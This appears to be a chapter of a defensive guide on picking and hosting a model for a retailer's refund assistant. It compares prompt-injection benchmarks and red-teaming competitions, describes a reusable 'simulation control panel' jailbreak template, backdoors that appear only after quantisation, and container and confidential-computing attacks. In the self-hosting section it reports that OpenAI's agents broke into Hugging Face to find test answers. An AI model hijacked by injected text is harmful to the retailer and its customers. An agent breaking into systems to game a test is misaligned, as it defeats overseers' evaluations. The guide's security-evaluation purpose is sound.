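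For each model, task and hiding place, CAISI picked whichever of the 31 attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success on another set. The top attack on the first set is partly the luckiest, and testing it on new scenarios removes that advantage. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

Public attacks are the easiest for a developer to train a model against. CAISI therefore ran an automated system that wrote new attacks for each model, tested them one at a time and kept track of the best. It repeated the search five times, but for only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. The agency concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

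The closed models in CAISI's security tests were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with the extra safeguards that ordinary customers get. The testers ran GLM-5.2, a DeepSeek V4 model and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on their own servers without extra safeguards. This reflects what a buyer gets by default, but the safeguards may explain part of the gap. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) criticize their own comparison of open and closed models for the same reason, since it sets complete systems against bare models.

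#### A government assessing foreign competitors

CAISI has an institutional interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and in NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI's hijacking benchmark is also private, which prevents developers from training on it but also keeps outsiders from repeating the test.

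None of this shows that the measurements are wrong. CAISI published findings favourable to GLM-5.2 and disclosed the difference in safeguards. The retailer can give the results some weight, and more where a tester with different interests has found the same thing.

A company choosing a model should also check what an official assessment measured. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examines how well Kimi K3 can attack other systems. It doesn't test whether attackers can hijack Kimi K3, so it doesn't help a company choose a model to read customers' emails.

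### A competition with 272,000 attacks

People often find attacks that a fixed list misses. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a Gray Swan competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

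The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who wants demanding attacks should therefore collect ones that beat the most resistant model available. An attacker can do the same without practising on the retailer's model.

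The scenarios made attacks easier in one way, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A dishonest seller would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because participants chose which models to attack and how hard to try.

Several developers whose models were in the competition sponsored it and contributed authors to the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from participants to limit bias. CAISI contributed to the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons as a way for users to learn the risks of different models.

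### Isolating the model's part in an agent's security

One retailer's assistant may be safer than another's because of its model or because of the tools around it. Bazinska and colleagues, mainly at the security company Lakera, designed the b3 benchmark to separate these two causes. An agent's orchestration code sends the model all the relevant text at every step, so testers can freeze the agent just before one step, insert an attack and score only the model's next output. The researchers call this frozen moment a *threat snapshot*.

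For the refund assistant, a snapshot taken just before the model requests a refund might contain the complaint, the order record and the seller's dispatch note. The tester can then swap in one model after another while everything else stays the same.

The benchmark covers ten imaginary agents, each with three levels of defence. The researchers built a game around these agents and kept the 210 strongest of the 194,331 different attacks that players submitted. The benchmark tests each model with 21 attacks at each of the 30 combinations of agent and defence level, running each attack five times, for 3,150 trials per model. Each trial gets a score from 0 to 1 for how close the attack came to its aim, and the model's *vulnerability score* is the average.

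Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the least vulnerable of 34 models, whether or not it reasoned step by step before answering. Reasoning improved most models' scores but worsened those of some very small models. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34, better than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

These scores don't measure whether the model does its job or how likely a poisoned document is to reach it. The researchers also chose the 210 attacks because they had succeeded against seven models, most of which were already old. Newer models may therefore look more resistant than they would against attacks developed for them.

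### The latest figures

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison, on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

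In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's test, and the best model from any other developer, Meta's Muse Spark, scored 16.5%. These scores don't establish that Opus 5 is still ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, because the attacks may have changed since then. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol are even harder to compare. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 97.13% of indirect injections on OpenAI's own test, but that failure rate of about 2.9% can't be compared with a rate measured within 15 attacks.

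Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its own public evaluations, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The release lists prompt injection separately from those 12, and Nvidia's model came last on it, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

Results also depend on which attacks a test uses, so a model that no test has broken may still be vulnerable to an attack that hasn't been tried. Reflection AI notes that Gray Swan tested Beam with an injection attacker it had trained against Claude models, which makes comparisons with other developers' models less reliable. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, another vendor's benchmark, claims to be the only known one with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with Gray Swan's 2.5% result.

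### What happens when attackers try again

Suppose each attack has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the figure is about 10% after 100 attempts and about 63% after 1,000. If the retailer's model is ten times as resistant, an attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success.

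Real results depart from this formula:

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed on 10% of attempts in one scenario and never in nine others, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak one and none of the others. The share broken is therefore 10%, not the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate.

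Two automated attack tools also tended to reuse a trick in new wording once it had worked, according to a study covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). If a model resists the trick, testing it against a hundred rewordings may add little information. The study also gives a reason to be wary of vendors who boast of testing against thousands of successful attacks. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from the other. The worst of three new attacks then hijacked the copy trained on more attacks in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, though the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups.

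However, a person who sees why an attack failed can improve the next one, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. In the competition, one participant used a template that told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With minor changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Three shortcuts that don't hold up

Testing takes time, and buyers may hope to judge a model's resistance from something easier to look up.

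#### "The more capable model is safer"

Dziemian and colleagues compared models' attack success rates with their scores on difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, with a correlation of −0.31, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. With so few models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both answered around 85% of the questions correctly, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

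Bazinska and colleagues found a clearer link between capability and security when they measured capability by performance on agent tasks. They suggest that better models are less likely to confuse their real instructions with text from outside. But the two most capable models in their study ranked only 8th and 14th for security, so while capability is a reason to shortlist a model, the model still needs to be tested.

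#### "The larger model is safer"

In the b3 results, larger versions of a model were no more secure than smaller ones when reasoning was off, and were sometimes less secure. With reasoning on, size helped modestly, and mostly when moving up from the very smallest models. F5 Labs' figures give even less support to the idea that larger models are more secure. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored higher than the 27-billion and 122-billion versions on both of the company's indexes.

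#### "The country of origin settles it"

Reflection AI's results from November 2026 don't support this shortcut, although CAISI's 2025 results seemed to. Reflection AI, an American company, planted the same message, made to look as if it came from the user, in 949 test episodes per model. It tested each model with and without a short *defence prompt*, an instruction to treat tool output as data and ignore any commands in it.

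| Model | Developer's country | Hijacked, no defence prompt | Hijacked, with defence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Beam | US | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | US | 32.5% | 5.2% |

Reflection AI had an incentive to present Beam favorably, so its report that several Chinese rivals resisted attack better is more credible than the opposite result would have been. DeepSeek's two Flash models also differ greatly from each other, so knowing who developed a model is a poor way to predict how well it resists attack.

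Models with near-zero scores may still be vulnerable to determined attackers. Reflection AI took its fixed message from a public benchmark, so developers could have trained their models to ignore it. Kimi K3 resisted that message every time, while the closely related Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.7% on Gray Swan's tracker.

Most of the closed models in these comparisons are American and many of the open-weight ones are Chinese, so it is easy to confuse the effect of a model's origin with the effect of its being open or closed. The American open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly, which suggests that training and added safeguards matter more than country of origin. Origin may still matter for legal reasons, or for how far the retailer trusts the people who trained the model. F5 Labs recommends assessing those questions separately from resistance to attack.

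### Open-weight and closed models

Closed models lead most recent tests of injection resistance that use adaptive attacks, but some other security differences favour open-weight models.

| | Open-weight model that the retailer runs | Closed model that a provider runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Weights and activations, but seldom the training data | Inputs and outputs only |
| Fixed versions | The retailer can keep the same files indefinitely | The provider may change or withdraw the model |
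| Safeguards | Anyone with the files can remove the refusal training, and the retailer must supply any filters | The provider maintains the filters, and customers ordinarily can't remove the refusal training |
| Fixing a weakness | The retailer can retrain the model or add defences, if it has the skills | The provider can fix the model for everyone, but the retailer has to wait |

CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. This matters less for the refund assistant, because a customer who writes to it can't edit the copy on the retailer's server. The main danger is that criminals will run their own copies for other purposes, which they can do whether or not the retailer uses the model.

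Open weights give the retailer's attackers one advantage. A dishonest seller who knows which model the assistant uses can practise on a private copy as often as he likes, so the retailer's logs will contain only the email that works. With a closed model, he could practise through the provider's service, but the provider might notice.

Closed and open-weight models also differ in who is responsible for repairs. When a provider improves a closed model or its filters, the retailer benefits without doing anything, although the change may cause problems elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't recall the old one. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that a company that hosts an open-weight model itself needs to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

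Some weaknesses can be reduced just by adding a prompt. Reflection AI's defence prompt cut successful attacks on GPT-OSS-120B from 32.5% to 5.2%, and on another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1%. Inkling was easier to hijack than GPT-OSS-120B without the prompt, but harder with it. Bazinska and colleagues found that the same models were the most secure at every level of defence, so such reversals may be uncommon among the most secure models. Still, the retailer should compare models with the defences it intends to use. A prompt that works against one fixed message may be much less effective against an attacker who knows about it.

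### Choosing a model for the refund assistant

Public scores can narrow the choice, but none of these tests used the retailer's instructions, tools or emails. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **List the harmful actions.** For this assistant, they include sending a refund to a stranger's account, approving a false claim and emailing one customer's details to another.
2. **Draw up a shortlist of three or four models.** Use recent tests of indirect injection in which attackers could adapt and make repeated attempts. Compare models only within one test, and check that it covered the exact version on offer, with the same safeguards.
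3. **Build about 40 scenarios.** Each needs a realistic customer email, a place where an outsider could plant text, one harmful action and a check that a program can carry out. The tools should connect to dummy services.
4. **Attack every model equally hard.** Allow 15 attempts per scenario, for example, and let the tester revise each attack after seeing the result. Include attacks that have worked on the most resistant model. Keep the assistant's instructions, tools and defence prompt as similar as possible.
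5. **Record two attack figures**: the share of attempts that succeeded, and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. The latter is closer to what a persistent thief would achieve.
6. **Run ordinary complaints too.** Reject a model that stays safe by failing to issue legitimate refunds.
7. **Treat small differences as ties.** Even if no attack succeeds in 40 scenarios, the true share of similar scenarios that would fail could plausibly be as high as 7%.

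Suppose attackers break one candidate in 2 scenarios, another in 3 and a third in 15. The retailer can drop the third. The difference between the other two could easily be chance, so the retailer should choose between them on cost, on how well they handle honest complaints, and on whether it can keep the version it tested.

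## Choosing where the model runs and who controls it

Who runs the model determines whether the retailer can keep the version it tested. The same weights can often run in several places, and each arrangement lets different companies read customers' emails, change the model or switch it off.

### Four arrangements for the refund assistant

The retailer could use the *developer's own API*, which lets the retailer's software send text to a model on the developer's machines and get text back. It could use a *cloud provider's model service*, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, perhaps from the company that already stores its order database. It could pay a *third-party host* to run a model with open weights. Or it could choose *self-hosting* and run open weights on its own machines or rented ones.

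| | Developer's API | Cloud provider's service | Third-party host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data | The developer | The cloud provider, and sometimes the developer | The host, and possibly the company it rents machines from | The retailer, and possibly the company it rents machines from |
| Who patches the serving software | The developer | The cloud provider | The host | The retailer |
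| Who can change the model | The developer | The developer issues versions, and the cloud provider decides which to offer | The host | The retailer |
| Who can keep logs | The developer and the retailer | The cloud provider and the retailer | The host and the retailer | The retailer |
| Who can cut off access | The developer | The cloud provider, or the developer by ending its deal with the cloud provider | The host | Whoever rents out the machines, if anyone |

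Contracts can change these entries, but a court order can override a contract. OpenAI normally deletes API logs after 30 days. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered the company to keep data it would otherwise have deleted, including data from many API customers. The order stayed in force until September.

A supplier's own suppliers may hold data too. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure use of its API website. In November 2025 an attacker copied a Mixpanel dataset containing limited information about API customers. OpenAI (2025) told customers that the attacker obtained no prompts, API keys or payment details. The retailer's exposure would have been small, but it would have come from a company it had probably never assessed.

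A host's general security also matters, and AI companies have a mixed record. The security company Wiz searched GitHub for keys and passwords leaked by 50 leading AI companies and found working ones from 65% of them, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025). One leak gave access to about a thousand private models. Half of Wiz's messages reporting the leaks got no reply or never arrived. Before signing a contract, the retailer can check whether a host has a working address for such reports.

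### Keeping customers apart on shared machines

Hosts usually put several customers on one machine, because an idle graphics processor (GPU) still costs money. Many separate the customers with containers, which give each program its own files and a restricted view of the machine but all share one kernel, the core of the operating system. Virtual machines are a stronger barrier because each has its own kernel.

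In July 2025 Wiz published details of a flaw it called NVIDIAScape. The flaw was in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, and an attacker could exploit it as follows:

1. The attacker, a customer of the host, supplies a container image, the package of files from which a container starts.
2. As the container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program outside it, with full administrator rights, to prepare the GPU.
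3. The helper accepts settings from the attacker's image. One of them, LD_PRELOAD, tells Linux to load a chosen library into a program before running it.
4. The helper looks for that library among the container's own files, where the attacker has put a malicious one. The attacker's code now runs on the host machine with administrator rights.

The image needed only three lines of instructions. Once outside the container, an attacker could read or alter the data and models of every other customer on the machine. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the vulnerable toolkit, though many of those never run a stranger's container. Nvidia rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.17.8. Anyone who couldn't update immediately could switch off the helper.

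A retailer that rents a hosted model can't install such a fix or confirm that the host has installed it. It can ask whether the host separates customers with virtual machines, as Wiz recommends. A retailer with its own machine doesn't share it with other customers, but it could still run a malicious image that one of its engineers downloaded.

Customers can also affect each other through cost-saving features. Many services cache the opening of a prompt so that later requests with the same opening run faster. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found seven API providers that shared this cache between customers. An outsider could time the responses to test whether somebody else had recently sent a particular text. The outsider has to guess the text first, so this is a far smaller danger to the retailer than a container escape.

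### Confidential computing

Virtual machines protect the retailer from other customers, but the host's own administrators can normally read everything in the machine's memory. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. Suppose the retailer wants to run its adapted model, which learned from real refund decisions, on a rented machine:

1. **Encrypted memory.** The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to the memory chips, using a key that stays inside the processor. An administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a matching mode that keeps the host out of the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the two chips.
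2. **Attestation.** When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified, and sends the result to the retailer.
3. **Checking.** The retailer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
4. **Release of the key.** If both checks succeed, the key server sends the key for the model's files through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The protected software can then decrypt the weights and start work.

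Without the key, the host has only encrypted files. If an administrator modified the software to copy every email, the software's hash would change and the retailer would withhold the key.

#### What it leaves exposed

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. The seller's hidden line would work just as well in encrypted memory, since the assistant has to read the email to answer it. The host can still switch the machine off, and it can see the size and timing of encrypted messages. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise the topic of a conversation with a language model from these two signals alone.

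#### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on confidential computing. In each, they placed a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and its memory, and exploited a weakness in the encryption. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the memory chip stores the same encrypted value both times. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values, or put back an old one, without knowing the key.

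- *Battering RAM* used an interposer that cost about $50 and worked with DDR4, an older type of memory. It redirected protected addresses to places the attacker controlled, and defeated protections from both Intel and AMD.
- *WireTap*, also on DDR4, recovered the key that an Intel processor used for attestation.
- *TEE.fail* extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the current standard, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors and also showed how to undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

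Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one machine's memory. The attacker can use the key to sign a report that describes a protected virtual machine and send it from an ordinary computer. The retailer's key server would accept the report and release the model's decryption key.

These attacks require physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD exclude them from the protection they promise. At a large cloud provider with guarded buildings, the attacker would probably have to be an employee or someone who had bribed one. A little-known host, however, always has physical access to its own servers. Confidential computing therefore protects the retailer least against a host it doesn't trust, even though that is where the retailer has the most reason to want it.

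### When a host serves a different model

A host can also save money by substituting a smaller model for the one it advertises, or by compressing the advertised model through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so quantising it to 4 bits could let it run on one large GPU instead of two. Many hosts openly say they quantise their models, and the effect on quality can be slight.

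Compression matters for security because the retailer may have tested the full version. Batzolis and colleagues warn that a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently after quantisation. A backdoor scan of the published files might therefore miss behaviour that appears only in the host's compressed copy, and the injection test results might not apply to that copy either.

#### How a statistical test detects substitution

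Sampling makes answers vary, so a single unexpected reply proves little. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole sets of answers:

1. The tester runs the published weights on a trusted machine and collects several answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the host, with the same settings, and collects as many answers.
3. For any two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same character. It averages this count over pairs of trusted answers, pairs of host answers, and mixed pairs. Then:

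*discrepancy = trusted average + host average − 2 × mixed average*

4. The program pools the answers, shuffles the labels "trusted" and "host" at random, and recalculates the discrepancy many times.

Suppose two trusted answers match at 60 positions on average, two host answers also match at 60, and a trusted answer and a host answer match at only 50. The discrepancy is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50 = 20. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give 20 or more, the discrepancy is unlikely to be due to chance, and the host is probably serving something else.

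The test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had released. The test doesn't show why a service's output differs, and the cause could be a different instruction template or a software bug.

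#### What the audits of 2025 and 2026 found

A host can unintentionally give customers a weaker system than they asked for, even when it runs the right weights. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b the same competition mathematics problems through different hosts. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reported scores of 93.3% at the best hosts and 80% at Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer traced Azure's result to an older version of the serving software, which ignored the setting for how long the model should reason.

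In September 2025, Moonshot published software that compares hosts of its Kimi K2 model. It checks whether the model calls tools in the same situations as on Moonshot's own service, and whether each call follows the required format. Some hosts' versions produced many malformed calls. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, but it released the software so that others could repeat the comparison. This check is more useful for the refund assistant than a mathematics score, because a malformed call could leave a refund unpaid.

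Unofficial resellers seem more likely to substitute a different model deliberately. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which claim to resell access to leading closed models. It identified 17 in 187 academic papers and audited three. Nearly 46% of its fingerprint tests, which identify a model by characteristic answers, failed to confirm the advertised model. A sample of three resellers can't represent the whole market, and certainly not established cloud services.

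A dishonest host can also make substitution hard to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers a host that sends only some requests to the cheaper model. If it diverts a randomly chosen share *q* of requests, the expected discrepancy shrinks to *q*² times its full value. Diverting one request in five reduces a discrepancy of 20 to 0.8, so the tester would need far more answers to notice. The host could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the model it promised. Cai and colleagues suggest attestation, since the hash could cover the model as well as the software, but it would have the weaknesses that the physical attacks exposed.

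The retailer can at least run its 40 attack scenarios through the service it will use, ask the provider to state the precision of the weights in writing, and repeat a few scenarios every week, written as ordinary emails.

### Gateways, frameworks and connectors that hold keys

Requests to a model often pass through other companies' software. A gateway sends each request to one of several models, an agent framework manages the steps of a task, and a connector links the assistant to a mailbox or database. Each may need to store an access key, so a break-in at one of these companies can affect the organization using the model, even if the company that was broken into never runs the model itself.

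OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, offers an online service called Console, where a team can share access to models from several developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) explains that Console stores the team's provider keys and uses them to make requests. This improves security because team members never see the keys, but it also puts many customers' keys in one place.

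Attackers broke into OpenCode on the night of 16 October 2026. The company confirmed the breach the next day in a post on X, which Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) reproduces. It said 1.4% of Console users were affected. In an email to those users, it blamed access to an old system it was already shutting down, and warned that the attackers might have obtained their keys for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenCode hasn't disclosed how the attackers got in, how it had stored the keys or how many it lost.

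Some customers soon noticed unexplained charges. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* relays individual reports of about $450, more than $700 and $1,700. Anthropic revoked keys it believed the attackers had, Google disabled others, and OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore access and refund credits. OpenCode linked the breach to *distillation*, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model, but it hasn't confirmed that the thieves used the stolen keys for this.

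People who kept their keys only in the OpenCode program on their own computers weren't affected. Console users had to revoke their keys at the provider, because a key deleted only from Console would still work for anyone who had a copy. The security company Safeguard recommended creating a replacement first, moving every program to it, revoking the old key, and then testing that the old key no longer works. That order avoids an interruption but leaves the thief with a working key for longer. If charges are already rising, the retailer should probably revoke the key at once and let staff handle refunds for an hour.

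Braintrust, a company that helps customers evaluate AI systems, is another case like OpenCode. Secure Blink (2026) reported that in May 2026 Braintrust told all its customers to replace their provider keys after somebody broke into a cloud account that held them. A retailer might have given Braintrust a key just to run tests before launch. If the retailer used the same key in the live assistant, a breach at Braintrust could interrupt refunds.

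#### Connectors can expose more than a bill

A stolen provider key mostly lets a thief buy model output at the retailer's expense, but a stolen connector credential can open the retailer's own records. An employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites, connected a tool called Context AI to his work Google account and let it read his whole Google Drive. Attackers then stole access tokens from Context AI that let them into customers' accounts without a password. According to OX Security, criminals later offered what they claimed was Vercel's internal database for $2 million.

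Trend Micro (2026) places the Vercel breach and the compromise of the LiteLLM gateway in a wider pattern of attacks on stored developer credentials. It recommends that companies assess connected apps as they would any other supplier, replace long-lived keys, and plan as if a provider will be breached. The retailer could use a separate key for each service that needs one, set a spending limit on each key, and keep a written list of who holds which. Both OX Security and Trend Micro sell security products, but these precautions don't require buying any.

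### Losing access to a model

Stored keys are also at the centre of a different problem, what happens when a developer stops supplying a model.

#### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a popular programming tool, let its users choose among several developers' models. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) cites a contract term that let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI described the 76 days as the longest notice the contract permitted. It would supply Cursor with no new models in the meantime.

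OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and cited earlier violations by Elon Musk's companies. It also had a commercial interest, since it sells a competing tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthened Codex and made access to models a means of competition.

The shutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal gives users the GPT-6 models and strengthens protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company has explained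 the protections in detail.

Cursor's customers had no part in the dispute and could not have prevented it, but they had to plan for a deadline that OpenAI lifted only on the day it was due. A company that spent those 76 days moving to another model did unnecessary work, but one that waited would have been unprepared if the talks had failed.

IDC notes that users could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor after the shutoff with their own API keys. The retailer could similarly hold its own contract with its model's developer, to protect itself against a dispute between the developer and the platform. But if the platform stores the retailer's key, a breach like the one at OpenCode could expose it. A platform that leaves the key on the retailer's own server avoids this problem.

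#### Running out of tokens

The retailer can lose access without any dispute if it uses up its allowance. Providers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text. *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) distinguishes input tokens, which the customer sends, from output tokens, which the model generates. On 22 October 2026, cyber security agencies from Canada, the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on managing token use.

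The agencies describe two attacks. *Denial of tokens* uses up an organisation's allowance or triggers its rate limits, so that legitimate users get no answers. *Denial of wallet* runs up the bill, for example by making a model repeatedly process its own output. ExecutiveGov (2026) also reports the agencies' warning that agents use more tokens as they work, because they reread earlier content at every step.

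A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this grows. Suppose the refund assistant starts with 4,000 tokens of instructions, policy and email, and each step adds 500. If it takes *n* steps, then:

*input tokens = 4,000n + 250n(n − 1)*

Handling an ordinary complaint takes three steps and 13,500 tokens. An email that tricks the assistant into looking up orders 40 times uses 550,000 tokens, about 41 times as many. Caching would reduce the cost of the repeated text, but limiting the number of steps would prevent most of that cost.

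The agencies advise organisations to rank their uses of AI in three tiers. Cyber defence and incident response come first, core business functions such as compliance come second, and routine work such as drafting emails comes last and can slow down when demand is high. The refund assistant probably belongs in the second tier. The agencies acknowledge that reserving capacity for the top tier costs extra. They also recommend alerts for unusual consumption, partly because a sudden rise may mean someone is extracting data.

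They also recommend spreading work across several providers, using smaller or locally run models for simple tasks, and keeping manual procedures for critical services. If two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for one provider. But if the retailer reaches both through one gateway that is down 0.5% of the time, it still loses access for about 44 hours a year.

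A second provider also adds security risks, because another company sees customers' emails, the retailer has another key to protect, and the backup is usually a different model. An attack that fails on the main model may succeed on the backup, so an attacker who can exhaust the main provider's allowance might choose which model reads his email. The retailer should test the backup against the same attack scenarios before relying on it. If it can't afford to, a queue for human staff is the safer fallback, though customers will wait longer.

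### Is self-hosting the cautious choice?

Self-hosting avoids several of these problems. No developer can withdraw the files, no host can compress them without notice, and no outside company needs to see customers' emails if the model runs on the retailer's own machines. Hosts also attract attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 to look for answers to a test.

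But the retailer then has to do the work that a host would have done, including patching the serving software, whose flaws can be serious. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described a flaw it called ShadowMQ, which began in Meta's Llama Stack. The program received messages over a network and loaded them with pickle, so anyone who could send it a message could run code on the machine. Developers had copied the same pattern into other widely used serving programs, including vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. A server running one of these programs could be exposed through pickle even if the model itself was stored in a safetensors file.

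Keeping up with patches is also difficult when suppliers don't announce them. In August 2026 Pillar Security reported a flaw, unrelated to the Console breach, in the version of OpenCode that runs on a developer's own computer. When a user logged in to a malicious tool server, the server could run code on the user's Windows machine. OpenCode's makers fixed the flaw on 28 September without publishing a security advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026). Vulnerability scanners rely on such advisories, so they wouldn't have flagged outdated copies. Pillar published its findings three weeks later, which also gave attackers a description of the flaw while some copies might still have been unpatched.

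Access control is the other common failure. In March 2026 a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran agents on a personal cloud server with a public address, protected only by a Google login. The researcher's app, built largely with AI-generated code, had a *fail-open* flaw, meaning that when the login check broke, the app let everyone in. METR (2026) found that the system was open to the public for several days and that an attacker reached it. The server held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. METR suspects the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI tools. The researcher had no access to METR's most sensitive data, which limited the damage.

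That server used other companies' models, but people who run their own make similar mistakes. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 computers on the open internet were running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Nearly half were set up to let the model call tools. Attackers therefore have plenty of exposed servers to find, but many of the computers were on home connections, so the figure is a poor measure of how often businesses make this mistake.

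If the retailer self-hosts, it can't run most of the closed models that lead recent tests of injection resistance, and it has to supply its own filters. Choosing a model that attackers hijack more often may protect emails from a host that was unlikely to misuse them, but make it easier for a dishonest seller to steal refunds. Connectors and gateways still hold keys wherever the model runs.

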